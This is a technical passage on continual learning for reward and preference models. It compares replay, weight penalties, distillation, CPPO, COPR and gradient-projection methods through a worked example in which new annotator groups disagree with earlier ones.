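In *CPPO*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) tested an actual reward model. They trained a network of 1.3 billion weights on comparisons of summaries of posts from Reddit's relationships forum, then continued on summaries of posts about other subjects, such as books and cooking. Accuracy on the relationships posts fell from 74.4% to 69.7%. With a parameter penalty during the second stage, it fell only to 72.0%, and accuracy on the new subjects was 74.8% instead of 75.0%. The penalty thus prevented about half of the loss while barely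 reducing accuracy on the new subjects. Each test set has more than 38,000 pairs, so the choice of test pairs can explain little of the difference. The comparisons were split by subject and not by annotator, so the two stages were not designed to have conflicting preferences, and the loss is probably forgetting in the strict sense. In that case, one would expect the penalty to interfere little with learning the new subjects, so this result is weak evidence of how well a penalty would work when new annotators disagree with the old ones.

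### Replay

Replay pools the new pairs with a stored sample of the old ones, called a buffer, instead of with all of them. Suppose the developer has 9,000 old pairs and 1,000 new ones, and keeps 5% of the old pairs, or 450. The incumbents' share of the training data falls from 90% under full pooling to 31%, and the bluntness weight settles at −0.38 instead of 0.8. Counting each stored pair 20 times would restore the old balance, but the network might memorize those pairs.

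A small replay buffer is much better at preventing forgetting than at preserving judgments the newcomers dispute. If the example included a weight for correct arithmetic, which the newcomers' pairs never test, only the incumbents' loss would depend on that weight. It would therefore keep its old value at the minimum however few old pairs the developer replayed. A 1% buffer can thus preserve what nobody disputes, but the outcome on disputed features depends on the exact share of old pairs. Experiments in which the old and new tasks hardly conflict will tend to find that buffer size matters little, and that finding will not carry over to groups that disagree.

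### Elastic weight consolidation

Sometimes the developer can't keep any old pairs. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces them with a penalty on changes to the weights. The developer first saves the old weights $\theta^{\text{old}}$. Next, while the old pairs are still available, the developer estimates for each weight $k$ an importance $F_k$, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight would alter the model's predictions on those pairs. Training on the newcomers' pairs then minimizes

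$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k F_k\,\big(\theta_k - \theta_k^{\text{old}}\big)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, derive a penalty of this form for language models. The goal is to keep the new model's outputs on the old inputs close to the old model's. They measure closeness with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is zero at the old weights and never negative, so its first derivative there is zero, and for small changes only the quadratic term matters. The coefficients of that term form a matrix called the Fisher information. For a billion weights the full matrix would have a billion times a billion entries, so the method keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight.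 This discards the information about which weights can change together without harm. The original EWC estimates the diagonal from fixed inputs with their labels, while Luo and colleagues average over text that the old model would write.

For a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, the diagonal takes a simple form. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two scores of an old pair and $p = \sigma(\Delta)$ the predicted probability. Then

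$$F_k = \mathbb{E}\left[p(1-p)\left(\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \theta_k}\right)^2\right].$$

A weight that affects no score difference among the old pairs has zero importance and can move freely. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the scores are tied, about 0.10 when one response leads by 2 points and below 0.01 at a lead of 5, so pairs that the old model orders confidently add little to any weight's importance. This is sensible for small weight changes, which could not reverse those pairs anyway, but less sensible if training on the new pairs moves the weights a long way.

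### Penalty strength as a voting weight

In the two-group example the incumbents' pairs never varied in local examples, so the importances are $F_1 = 1$ and $F_2 = 0$. With a strength of 9, training minimizes

$$\tfrac12(t_1+1)^2 + \tfrac12(t_2-1)^2 + \tfrac92(t_1-1)^2.$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $(t_1+1) + 9(t_1-1) = 0$ and $t_2 - 1 = 0$, so the weights end at (0.8, 1). Pooling gives the same weights when the incumbents supply 90% of the pairs and the newcomers 10%, because the penalty term is nine times the incumbents' loss, rebuilt from the old weights and their importances without the data. In general, a strength of $\lambda$ counts the incumbents' loss $\lambda$ times as much as the newcomers'. A strength of 1 counts the two equally, and a strength of 3 matches the row of the pooling table where the newcomers supply a quarter of the pairs.

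Developers usually choose $\lambda$ by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on a test set. A test set of old pairs favors a high $\lambda$, while one of new pairs favors a low one. The mix of pairs in the test set therefore determines how much each group's judgments count, though few people would think of it that way.

The correspondence is exact only because the losses in the example are parabolas. In a real network, the penalty approximates the old loss near the old weights, and the approximation gets worse farther away. Penalties and pooling also respond differently to the amount of new data. If the newcomers supply 10,000 pairs instead of 1,000, pooling with the 9,000 old pairs moves the bluntness weight from 0.8 to −0.05. Under the penalty it stays at 0.8, because $L_{\text{new}}$ is an average over the new pairs, so the newcomers' share of the influence stays at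 a tenth however many of them take part.

Repeating the update has the opposite effect if the developer resets the penalty each time. Suppose the newcomers keep supplying new batches, and each round penalizes changes from the latest weights with the same strength of 9. The bluntness weight falls from 1 to 0.8, then 0.62, then 0.46, and drops below zero in the seventh round. Each round gives the previous model nine tenths of the influence, but that model already reflects some of the newcomers' judgments, so the incumbents' share shrinks by a tenth every time. A developer who wants to preserve the incumbents' influence has to keep the original weights and importances as well as the latest ones.

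A simpler penalty leaves out the importances and applies the same strength to every weight. With a strength of 9, $t_1$ is still 0.8, but the second equation becomes $(t_2-1) + 9t_2 = 0$, so $t_2$ is only 0.1.

| Method | Weights $(t_1, t_2)$ | Incumbents' loss | Newcomers' loss | Blunt reply preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling, 90:10 | (0.8, 1) | 0.02 | 1.62 | 45% |
| Importance-weighted penalty, strength 9 | (0.8, 1) | 0.02 | 1.62 | 45% |
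| Plain penalty, strength 9 | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.02 | 2.03 | 67% |

The plain penalty blocks a change that the newcomers wanted and nobody opposed. It raises the newcomers' loss by 0.41 without reducing the incumbents' loss, which is the same in all three rows. In the phone-bill case, the blunt, generic reply still ranks first. A low learning rate or early stopping has the same effect to a lesser degree, because it also holds back every change, disputed or not.

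### Distillation from the old model

Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. To protect old judgments this way, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the old reward model, has it score pairs of responses and converts each score difference into a probability $p_{\text{old}}$. While the new model learns from the newcomers' labels, an added loss term,

$$-\,p_{\text{old}}\log p_{\text{new}} - (1-p_{\text{old}})\log(1-p_{\text{new}}),$$

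pulls its probabilities towards the old ones. The method needs no human labels for these pairs. It also copies the old model's mistakes.

The result depends heavily on which pairs the old model scores. If the developer uses the incumbents' pairs, which vary only in bluntness, the added term penalizes changes in $t_1$ and leaves $t_2$ free. At a strength of 9 the result is again (0.8, 1). A well-known variant, Learning without Forgetting, uses the new pairs instead, which is convenient when the old ones are gone. The newcomers' pairs vary in both features, and the old model gives local examples a weight of 0. The added term therefore holds $t_2$ near 0 as well, and training ends at (0.8, 0.1), as with the plain penalty. Distillation on the new pairs thus treats the incumbents as indifferent to local examples, although they never expressed a view on them.

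Researchers disagree about whether staying close to the old model on new inputs prevents forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained models on new tasks in many ways and found that the KL divergence from the old model, measured on the new task, predicted how much each one forgot. A single curve accounted for 96% of the variation in a small image experiment and 71% in language models. Luo and colleagues reply that drift on the *old* inputs matters instead. In their experiments with models that read both images and text, penalizing drift on the new inputs failed to reduce forgetting and made the new tasks harder to learn. Both findings can be true, because a quantity may predict forgetting across training runs without being the right one to penalize. The example favors Luo and colleagues, because pairs that never test arithmetic can't show that the model's scores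 for arithmetic are changing.

### CPPO and COPR

Two methods from 2023 to 2025 adapted these ideas to preference training. Before then, the usual way to handle changing preferences was to regularly retrain the reward model and the language model on all the data.

The reward-model test on Reddit summaries was a preliminary step in the work on CPPO (continual proximal policy optimization). Its main subject is the language model that learns from the reward model's scores. Zhang and colleagues added to the usual objective a retention term for each answer $x$,

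$$\big(\log P_{\text{new}}(x) - \log P_{\text{old}}(x)\big)^2,$$

which penalizes any change in how probable the answer is. Two weights per answer then control how much the model learns from it and how much of its old probability it retains. If an answer is probable and scores well, both weights go up. If it is probable but scores badly, or scores well but is improbable, the learning weight goes up and the retention weight goes down. For an improbable answer with a low score both go down, since it may be noise. Answers in the middle range keep normal weights.

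CPPO uses the current reward model's scores to decide which old behavior to protect. Zhang and colleagues justify this by assuming that the old and new reward models give about the same scores on old prompts. That is roughly right when the subjects change but the annotators' tastes don't, but it fails on disputed answers when new annotators disagree with the incumbents. CPPO would still protect old behavior that the new annotators also like, but the updated reward model would give low scores to the blunt replies the incumbents prefer. CPPO would then lower those replies' retention weight, and the language model would move away from them faster than it would under a uniform penalty.

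*COPR* (continual optimal policy regularization; Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) does not use a separate reward model. For each prompt, it takes several responses that annotators have ranked and the old language model's probabilities for them. It raises the probabilities of responses near the top of the ranking, lowers those near the bottom, and rescales them all to sum to one. The new model learns to match this target. For a small sample of old prompts, the developer stores the earlier targets, a few numbers per prompt, and requires that the model end up no further from them than it was when the new training began. A multiplier enforces this limit by growing while the model is too far from the old targets and shrinking when it is closer than required, so the developer doesn't have to choose a strength in advance.

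In the two-group example, automatic adjustment gives the incumbents a veto. Their loss is 0 at the start, so the requirement rules out any change in $t_1$, and the best permitted point is (1, 1). The model then fits the newcomers' local examples but makes no move towards their view on bluntness, which leaves them with a loss of 2. Full pooling would have given them at least a tenth of the vote. Zhang and colleagues say that their method counters "preference collapse", in which training drives probabilities towards 0 or 1 and minority preferences drop out. Their targets leave some probability on lower-ranked responses, but each target comes from a single ranking, so a minority whose view is not reflected in that ranking gains little.

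An earlier manuscript, *COPR* (2024), has the most detailed comparison. A language model with 7 billion weights learned three tasks in turn: answering questions, summarizing posts and completing film reviews. Automatic scorers rated its output on each task from 0 to 1. Forgetting is the drop from a task's best previous score to its final score, averaged over the earlier tasks.

| Training | Average final score | Forgetting |
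|---|---|---|
| Preferred answers only, one task after another | 0.720 | 0.043 |
| The same with distillation from the old model | 0.732 | 0.017 |
| The same with EWC | 0.736 | 0.013 |
| DPO with 5% replay | 0.758 | 0.024 |
| COPR with 5% replay | 0.774 | 0.029 |
| Retraining on all the data | 0.786 | |

EWC removes more than two thirds of the forgetting. COPR forgets over twice as much as EWC but ends with a higher score, which is possible because forgetting is measured from each method's own peak. The first three methods are not trained on the rejected answers, so they learn less and their scores have less room to fall. COPR comes close to full retraining, and the scores for retraining vary so much between runs that the remaining gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

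Without the constraint on old targets, the average score falls to 0.700 and forgetting rises to 0.054. The size of the buffer matters much less, with an average score of 0.764 when the developer keeps 1% of the old data and 0.784 with 10%. This pattern is to be expected when tasks differ but do not conflict. *COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2024) tests the first version of the method on comparisons from 18 subject areas, divided into three parts. Training on the later parts raised scores on the earlier ones by 0.027 on average. None of these experiments added a new population.

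Later methods mostly aim for the same protection with less stored data. Luo and colleagues record which weights moved furthest during earlier training and penalize further changes to those, which avoids estimating importances. In the two-group example this picks out the right weight, since the incumbents' data moved $t_1$ and left $t_2$ where it started. Their penalty grows with the absolute size of the change instead of its square, which alters the voting rule. Below a strength of 2 the newcomers shift $t_1$ part of the way, and from 2 upwards it doesn't move at all. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes a more radical alternative, a reward model that infers a person's preferences from a few examples in its input and so needs no retraining when preferences change. The examples include how long people took to choose, because choices alone do not always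 reveal the preferences behind them.

### Who sets the old data's share?

*Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the share of old data during training, whereas most work on replay treats it as a setting to tune. Its experiments concern language models that continue learning from legal or German text, not preferences. At each step, the method scores old and new examples and fills the batch with the highest-scoring ones. A new example's score is the gap between its current loss and the loss of a specialist model trained only on the new text. An old example's score is how far its loss has risen since the start of this continued training. Old text makes up none of the batch at first and between 19% and 32% of it late in training. On legal text, this method cut forgetting by 43% compared with a model that trained on a fixed 10% share of old text and learned the new material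 equally well.

Where the two groups disagree, the same rule would give them roughly equal influence. As the model moves toward the newcomers' judgments, its loss on the incumbents' pairs rises, and the rule treats this as forgetting. It would replay old pairs until the two groups' excess losses were about equal. In the two-group example, that happens at (0, 1), the outcome of a 50:50 pool, even if one group supplied nine times as many pairs as the other. Equal influence may be defensible, but a developer who turned on the method to save computing time would adopt it without having considered it.

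When several groups are added one after another, the earlier groups also compete with each other for replay. Qiu (2026), in *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, studied a small language model that learned five skills in sequence, each from a specialist model. Replay meant also training on prompts from the earlier skills during each stage, with the model's own previous version as the teacher. Without replay, the model finished 6.2 points below one that learned all five skills together. It recovered 3.8 of those points when the earlier skills shared one replay budget, and 5.8 when each earlier skill had a fixed number of replay steps.

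If the skills were groups of annotators, a shared replay budget would shrink each older group's share whenever a new group was added. A fixed allotment for each older group would protect those groups but serve the newest one less well, as the newest skill scored lower under Qiu's fixed allotment. It would also require much more compute as groups were added, because the total number of replay steps grows with the square of the number of stages.

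### When the old pairs are gone

Developers may lack the old pairs because a license expired, because privacy rules required deletion, or because they started from somebody else's published model and never had them. Zhang and colleagues designed the CPPO experiments for this last situation. EWC still works if someone computed the weight importances while the old pairs were available. Memory Aware Synapses, the penalty in the CPPO reward-model test, rates each weight by how much the model's output changes when that weight changes, so it needs old prompts and responses but no labels. Distillation needs only the old model and some text for it to score.

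When the original training data is unavailable, other data can sometimes replace it. Thede and colleagues did not have the original training text of Qwen3.5, a language model from Alibaba, so they replayed text from a different model's training set while training Qwen3.5 on German. With 32% replay, the rise in loss on general text shrank from 0.419 to 0.019. The decline on benchmark tasks shrank less, from 0.108 to 0.039, so the loss figure alone would have overstated how much the replay preserved. Substituting data is harder to justify for preferences, because general text from different sources teaches much the same grammar and facts, while comparisons from other annotators reflect those annotators' tastes. The nearest equivalent is to collect new prompts and label them with the old reward model, which preserves the model's errors along with the original annotators' judgments.

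If deletion leaves no held-out incumbent pairs, the developer also can't measure how accuracy on the incumbents' judgments has changed, or tell whether a drop comes from forgetting or from the newcomers overruling them. The developer then has to guess how strong to make the penalty, and so how much weight to give the incumbents. If the terms of the data allow it, keeping a few hundred old pairs that the newcomers have also judged is more useful for this check than keeping a much larger buffer of pairs that only the incumbents judged.

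## What does gradient projection protect, and who pays for it?

Replay and penalties change the loss that training minimizes. Gradient projection leaves the newcomers' loss unchanged and instead removes from each training step the part that would raise the loss on the old data. In the two-group example, the newcomers get all they want on local examples and almost nothing on bluntness. The method works more like a veto for the incumbents than a weighted vote, although the veto is easy to weaken by accident.

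### The projection rule

The gradient of a loss records, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Ordinary training computes the gradient $g$ on a batch of new pairs and moves the weights a small distance $\eta$ the other way, by $-\eta g$. Projection also needs a reference gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$, which the developer computes on a batch of old pairs. The step changes the old loss by about $-\eta\, g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}$. If the inner product $g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}$ is positive, the step helps both groups and goes ahead unchanged. If it is negative, the step would raise the old loss, and the developer uses this gradient instead:

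$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{ref}}.$$

The new gradient is perpendicular to $g_{\text{ref}}$, so the old loss doesn't change to first order (for steps small enough that the curvature of the loss doesn't matter).

This is the rule of A-GEM (averaged gradient episodic memory), which Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* as a more efficient version of an earlier method, GEM. GEM keeps a separate gradient for every earlier task and doesn't allow any task's loss to rise. A-GEM draws one random batch from the stored examples of all earlier tasks and only keeps the average loss on that batch from rising. The two methods differ once a third group of annotators arrives. GEM still protects each earlier group separately, but under A-GEM a step that hurts one earlier group can pass if it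 helps another enough, and the group with more stored pairs counts for more in the average. Chaudhry and colleagues accept this trade-off because GEM can block a step that would raise one task's loss even when the average loss would fall.

### Stored directions and protected subspaces

Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), from *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019), is stricter. After training on the old task, it takes a sample of old examples and stores the gradients of the model's output for them, instead of the examples themselves. It then removes from every later step any component along those gradient directions, whether or not that component would do any harm.

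The gradient of the output and the gradient of the loss can differ greatly in size. For a reward model, the relevant output is the score difference $\Delta$ between the two responses in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry loss has the gradient

$$\nabla \ell = -(1-p)\,\nabla \Delta, \qquad p = \sigma(\Delta).$$

The factor $1-p$ is 0.5 when the two scores are tied, 0.12 when the preferred response leads by 2 points and below 0.01 when it leads by 5. A-GEM's reference gradient therefore comes mostly from old pairs that the model orders wrongly or correctly by a small margin, and little of it comes from pairs ordered correctly by a wide margin. OGD stores $\nabla \Delta$ without this factor, so it protects both groups of pairs.

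In their test, a small network learned to read handwritten digits in five rounds, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed way. After all five rounds, accuracy on the first shuffle was 60.6% without protection, 64.5% with elastic weight consolidation, 79.5% with OGD and 85.5% with A-GEM. Training that could revisit all the earlier data reached 93.2%. No image had competing labels, so the results concern only forgetting.

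OGD needs a lot of memory for large models. Each stored direction has one entry per model weight, so at two bytes per entry, a direction for a model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes. The 200 directions used for the digits would take 3.2 terabytes. The stored directions also go out of date as the weights change. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) prove in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* that OGD resists forgetting in an idealized regime where the network's output is roughly linear in its weights, and they describe how real networks depart from it. A reward model with a fixed backbone and a trainable linear head is exactly linear in its trainable weights, so $\nabla \Delta$ is the difference between the two responses' features and never changes. But if the head has 4,096 weights, 4,096 sufficiently varied old pairs would leave no free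 direction, and the new annotators' pairs could not change the model.

*OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes its protected directions from the weights. The method first trains a language model on one preference, such as harmlessness. It then splits the resulting change in each weight matrix into perpendicular directions, ordered by strength, and confines later training to the weak ones. Because later training can make a weak direction strong, the method scales up a number of weak directions in advance, checks how far the reward on the first preference shifts, and permits training in as many of them as a set tolerance allows. The accompanying theorem is less useful than it looks because, as printed, it limits how much the safety score can rise, although the purpose is to stop it from falling.

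*OrthAlign* trained two language models on two datasets, first for harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness. Its method raised the harmlessness rate by 35 to 51 points compared with ordinary DPO. The change in helpfulness ranged from a 6-point loss to a 3-point gain, and truthfulness moved by about a point either way. Nearly all of the benefit therefore went to the first objective, with fairly little loss on the later ones.

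A further test suggests that helpfulness lost little under gradient projection because it didn't need the protected directions. When Lin and colleagues opened 26 directions to helpfulness training instead of 12, harmlessness fell from 93.8% to 81.3%, while helpfulness hardly changed beyond 14 directions. But these are objectives in a language model, and two groups of annotators who want opposite things from the same answers could not be separated with so little loss.

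### Methods that treat both sides alike

Unlike OGD, A-GEM and *OrthAlign*, PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients) does not privilege the earlier data, at least in its formula. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, designed it to remedy slow or unstable training when a network learns several tasks at the same time, not to protect earlier judgments. If two gradients conflict, the method removes from each the part that opposes the other, then adds up what remains. They consider conflict harmful only when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss is sharply curved, so that a step overshoots. Otherwise, averaging the gradients normally leads to the right compromise.

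Yu and colleagues prove that, for two convex losses, PCGrad either reaches the minimum of the combined loss or stops at a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed. They consider stopping at such a point unlikely in practice because gradients from small batches are noisy. But it is the natural outcome when two groups disagree about one feature and the gradients are exact.

Quinton and Rey (2024), in *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization*, go further and choose every step so that, to first order, no objective gets worse. Under standard assumptions, including convex losses, their method converges to the Pareto front, the set of outcomes where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. This doesn't settle the disputed question, because in the two-group example every point with $t_2 = 1$ and $t_1$ between −1 and 1 is on the front. A developer can also give the objectives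 different weights, but this makes little difference if training starts from the incumbents' optimum. Any real movement on bluntness would then make the incumbents worse off, which the method rules out whatever the weights.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state their priorities openly in *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, which trains a shopping assistant to pick out and explain terms in product descriptions. Accuracy and completeness come first, and users' tastes can affect the update only in the directions left over. The paper describes the conflicts as "redundant information" that projection filters out. Applying the same approach to two groups of annotators would mean calling the newcomers' disagreement redundant. The formula as printed doesn't filter anything, however. It rewrites the summed gradient in new coordinates that span all the original gradients, which gives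 the same sum. Only a later step, which clips the coordinates, changes the update.

### What the newcomers get in the two-group example

Suppose the developer starts from the old weights (1, 0), trains on the newcomers' pairs with a step size of 0.05, and applies the A-GEM rule. The two gradients are

$$g = (t_1 + 1,\; t_2 - 1), \qquad g_{\text{ref}} = (t_1 - 1,\; 0).$$

At the start, $g = (2, -1)$. The old model minimizes the incumbents' loss, so the reference gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ is $(0, 0)$ and the rule leaves the first step unchanged. The weights move to (0.9, 0.05). Now $g = (1.9, -0.95)$ and $g_{\text{ref}} = (-0.1, 0)$, with an inner product of −0.19. The rule removes the whole first component of the step, and the same happens at every later step. The weight on bluntness stays at 0.9 while the weight on local examples climbs to 1.

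The training therefore ends at (0.9, 1), where the incumbents' loss is 0.005 and the newcomers' is 1.805. Pooling gives the same weights when the newcomers supply 5% of the pairs, which matches the step size of 0.05. The two match because the single free step moves $t_1$ by twice the step size, while pooling moves it by twice the newcomers' share of the pairs. In this example, the step size therefore determines how much the newcomers' judgments on bluntness count, although developers normally choose it to keep training stable.

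OGD doesn't allow even the free step, because the score differences on the incumbents' pairs depend on $t_1$ no matter how well the old model fits those pairs. So $t_1$ never moves, and training ends at (1, 1). PCGrad ends almost where A-GEM does, at about (0.91, 1). Its formula is symmetric, but training starts from the incumbents' model. From a neutral start at (0, 0), the same rule would end near (0.2, 1).

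| Version | Final weights $(t_1, t_2)$ | Incumbents' loss | Newcomers' loss | Blunt reply preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-GEM rule | (0.9, 1) | 0.005 | 1.805 | 48% |
| OGD | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 50% |
| PCGrad | (0.91, 1) | 0.004 | 1.82 | 48% |
| A-GEM rule, noisy reference gradient | (0.47, 1) | 0.14 | 1.08 | 37% |
| A-GEM rule with momentum | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27% |

The last two rows show how easily noise in the reference gradient weakens the veto. In practice, this gradient is estimated from a small batch, so it is never exact. Suppose it is off by 0.5 in either direction with equal probability. At the start, half of the batches then give a gradient that wrongly implies the incumbents favor less bluntness, and the full step goes through. Nothing moves the weight back, because the incumbents' pairs can only block steps. The weight on bluntness therefore falls until even the most misleading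 batch shows a conflict, which happens at 0.47. Training on a pooled dataset would give about the same weight if the newcomers supplied a quarter of the data.

Momentum, a standard way to smooth training, has a larger effect here. In its common form, each step also repeats 90% of the previous one, so the first, unopposed gradient keeps acting after the rule has started to block new ones. Its effects add up to ten times the original step, and bluntness ends at 0, as in a 50:50 pool. With a much smaller step size, this effect would almost disappear. A developer who uses projection to protect the incumbents can therefore end up with anything from a complete veto to an even split, depending on settings that developers don't usually think of as choices between people.

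In every row $t_2$ reaches 1, because the incumbents' pairs never varied in local examples. With exact gradients and small steps, the newcomers can change the model only where the old data did not constrain it, so they lose out on questions the incumbents answered. The method treats the incumbents as indifferent on questions they were never asked, but they may not be, and the change may then harm them. Suppose they dislike local names as much as the newcomers like them, so that their full loss contains another term, $\tfrac12(t_2+1)^2$. Moving $t_2$ from 0 to 1 then raises that term from 0.5 to 2. None of the methods would block the move, and held-out incumbent pairs of the same kind as the training pairs would show no damage.

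### HPSv3++, an image reward model

The most direct test on a reward model is *HPSv3++* (2026), which extends HPSv3, a model that scores computer-generated images by how much people would like them. HPSv3 was trained on comparisons of images from older generators, and *HPSv3++* adds comparisons of images from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator. For each prompt, annotators picked the best and worst of six images, once for how well they followed the prompt and once for how good they looked. About 212,000 pairs remained after a filter dropped labels contradicted by two automatic judges, one of them HPSv3 itself. Because the annotators, the images and the question all changed, the experiment tests adaptation to a new domain more than disagreement between populations.

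In the first stage of training, each step used one batch of new pairs and one batch of old pairs drawn from the 285,000 in the old training set. The paper calls the method orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) and cites Farajtabar and colleagues, but the printed rule is A-GEM's. It uses the gradient of the loss on an old batch and projects only when that gradient's inner product with the new batch's gradient is zero or negative. A-GEM projects only when the inner product is negative, but this makes no practical difference because at zero there is nothing to subtract. The mislabeling matters because OGD, unlike the A-GEM rule, would have protected pairs that the old model already ordered with confidence, and could have done without the old data during training.

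| Model | Old benchmark | New pairs, appearance | New pairs, following the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3, original backbone | 76.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| HPSv3, newer backbone | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| After training with projection | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |

Accuracy on the old benchmark fell by 1.1 points, from 77.6% to 76.5%, while accuracy on the new pairs rose by 7.5 points for appearance and 12.4 for following the prompt. But before this stage, the developers had moved HPSv3 to a newer backbone, which lowered accuracy on the new pairs by 6 to 7 points. Compared with the original HPSv3 (first row), the model gained only 0.2 points on appearance and 6.5 on following the prompt.

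It is also impossible to say how much the projection contributed, because the ablation table has no row for plain fine-tuning (the same training on the same pairs without the projection). In the CPPO test on summaries, a reward model without protection lost 4.7 points on its old subjects, so a loss of 1.1 points may be a good result. But the learning rate was very low and the model trained on the new pairs only once, and either could have kept the drop small without the projection. A row for pooling would also have been useful, since the developers had all the old pairs. The final model scores 86.7% on the old benchmark, but that gain came from a second stage that used other techniques.

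The optimizer may also undo some of the projection's protection. *HPSv3++* trained with AdamW, a variant of the common optimizer Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so a step that was perpendicular to the reference gradient before the division may not be perpendicular afterwards. For example, if the reference gradient is (1, 1), a projected gradient of (1, −1) leaves the reference loss unchanged to first order. If AdamW then doubles the second entry relative to the first, the result is (1, −2), which conflicts with the reference gradient again.

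Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, found that this interaction can undo most of the protection. They studied methods that shrink the gradient along protected directions. When the gradient there shrinks by half, Adam's divisor also shrinks by about half, and the step returns to roughly its old size. In a small language model that learned eight overlapping kinds of text in turn, forgetting was 13.2 points without protection and 12.5 to 12.8 with four projection methods. Replaying 0.5% of the old data brought it down to 11.6. Computing Adam's divisor from the unprojected gradient, and weakening the projection when old and new directions overlapped heavily, brought it down to 9.4. On an easier sequence, ordinary projection cut forgetting from 12.6 to between 10.3 and 10.8. The HPSv3++ rule removes a conflicting component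 entirely instead of shrinking it, so these figures don't transfer directly, but they are a good reason to measure how much protection it provides.

### Forgetting without opposed gradients

Gradient projection is based on the assumption that new training damages old judgments because the new and old gradients point against each other. Bhandari and colleagues checked this in eight runs that trained on successive objectives. During the second stage, they measured the cosine of the angle between the current gradient and one computed on a fixed batch from the first objective. The cosine is −1 for exactly opposed gradients and 0 for perpendicular ones. Its average in each run was between −0.007 and +0.028, yet accuracy on the first objective fell in five of the runs.

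This suggests that the A-GEM rule would have helped little. At a cosine of −0.007, it removes a component only 0.7% as long as the gradient, so the step barely changes. In the run with a cosine of +0.028, the gradients agreed slightly on average and the rule would usually have left the step alone, yet helpfulness still fell. Bhandari and colleagues suspect indirect causes, such as drift in the model's representations or the mere absence of the old data from training. They call their evidence suggestive because they measured only the adapters and took five to eight readings per run.

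One reply from defenders of projection is that an average can hide conflicts. A batch's average gradient may be perpendicular to the new step even when the gradients of many individual pairs are not, so some pairs gain and others lose. The mixed changes in individual pairs are consistent with this. It would be a reason to prefer methods that protect many directions, such as OGD, over A-GEM, which protects one.

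Curvature offers another. When the weights move by $\delta$, the old loss changes by about

$$g_{\text{ref}} \cdot \delta + \tfrac12\, \delta^{\top} H \delta,$$

where the matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the old loss. *PLATE* (2026) points out that the first term is close to zero in a well-trained model, which leaves the second to cause most of the forgetting. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) likewise attributes forgetting to the squared distance moved and the curvature in that direction. The free step in the two-group example is a case of this. The reference gradient is zero, and the incumbents lose anyway. The reply is incomplete, however. After that one step, the cosine in the example jumps to −0.89, whereas in the real runs it stayed near zero. Noise may explain part of the gap. A gradient from a small batch is mostly random, and random parts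 dilute the cosine, while a small systematic conflict can add up over hundreds of steps.

The optimizer's step also differs from the current gradient, because momentum carries older gradients forward. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson, 2026) found that a language model can lose old answers even while the current gradient acts to preserve them, mainly because of older gradients from the new task. This could explain why forgetting occurs even when the gradients are perpendicular, but it doesn't justify a rule that edits only the current gradient. The effect may matter less for reward models, which only have to tell answers apart. In that study, the model became less likely to produce the old answers, but its ability to tell them apart usually improved.

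The last reply is that projection works, whatever the reason. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, present conflict between gradients as one of several causes of lost abilities. They removed the part of each safety-training step that lay along gradients for general abilities. The average gain across safety and general benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 42.7% on one language model and from 19.7% to 33.0% on another. The gains in *OrthAlign* also support projection. But blocking any set of directions limits how the model can change, which alone might reduce forgetting. A control that blocked the same number of randomly chosen directions would show whether the choice of directions matters. For a reward model, an easier check is to log how often the rule fires and how much of each step it removes. If it fires rarely and removes under 1%, a small drop in the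 incumbents' accuracy is probably not due to the projection.

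## What happens to disagreement when each population gets its own output head or weights?

Pooling, penalties and gradient projection all produce one set of scores, so in the two-group example each requires choosing a single weight for bluntness. A developer can postpone that choice by giving each group some weights of its own and sharing the rest of the network. The incumbents then keep (1, 0), the newcomers get (−1, 1), and both groups have a loss of 0. How well this works for real newcomers depends on what the shared part of the network can represent. The developer still has to decide which answer to give when both groups must receive the same one.

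### A second head

The simplest design freezes the backbone and trains a second head on the new annotators' preference pairs. If the backbone produces 4,096 features, the new head has 4,096 weights, compared with several billion in the backbone. Fitting the head is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features, a convex problem in which any local minimum is also a global one. The original annotators' head and the features it receives stay the same, so its scores can't change and the model can't forget what it learned from them.

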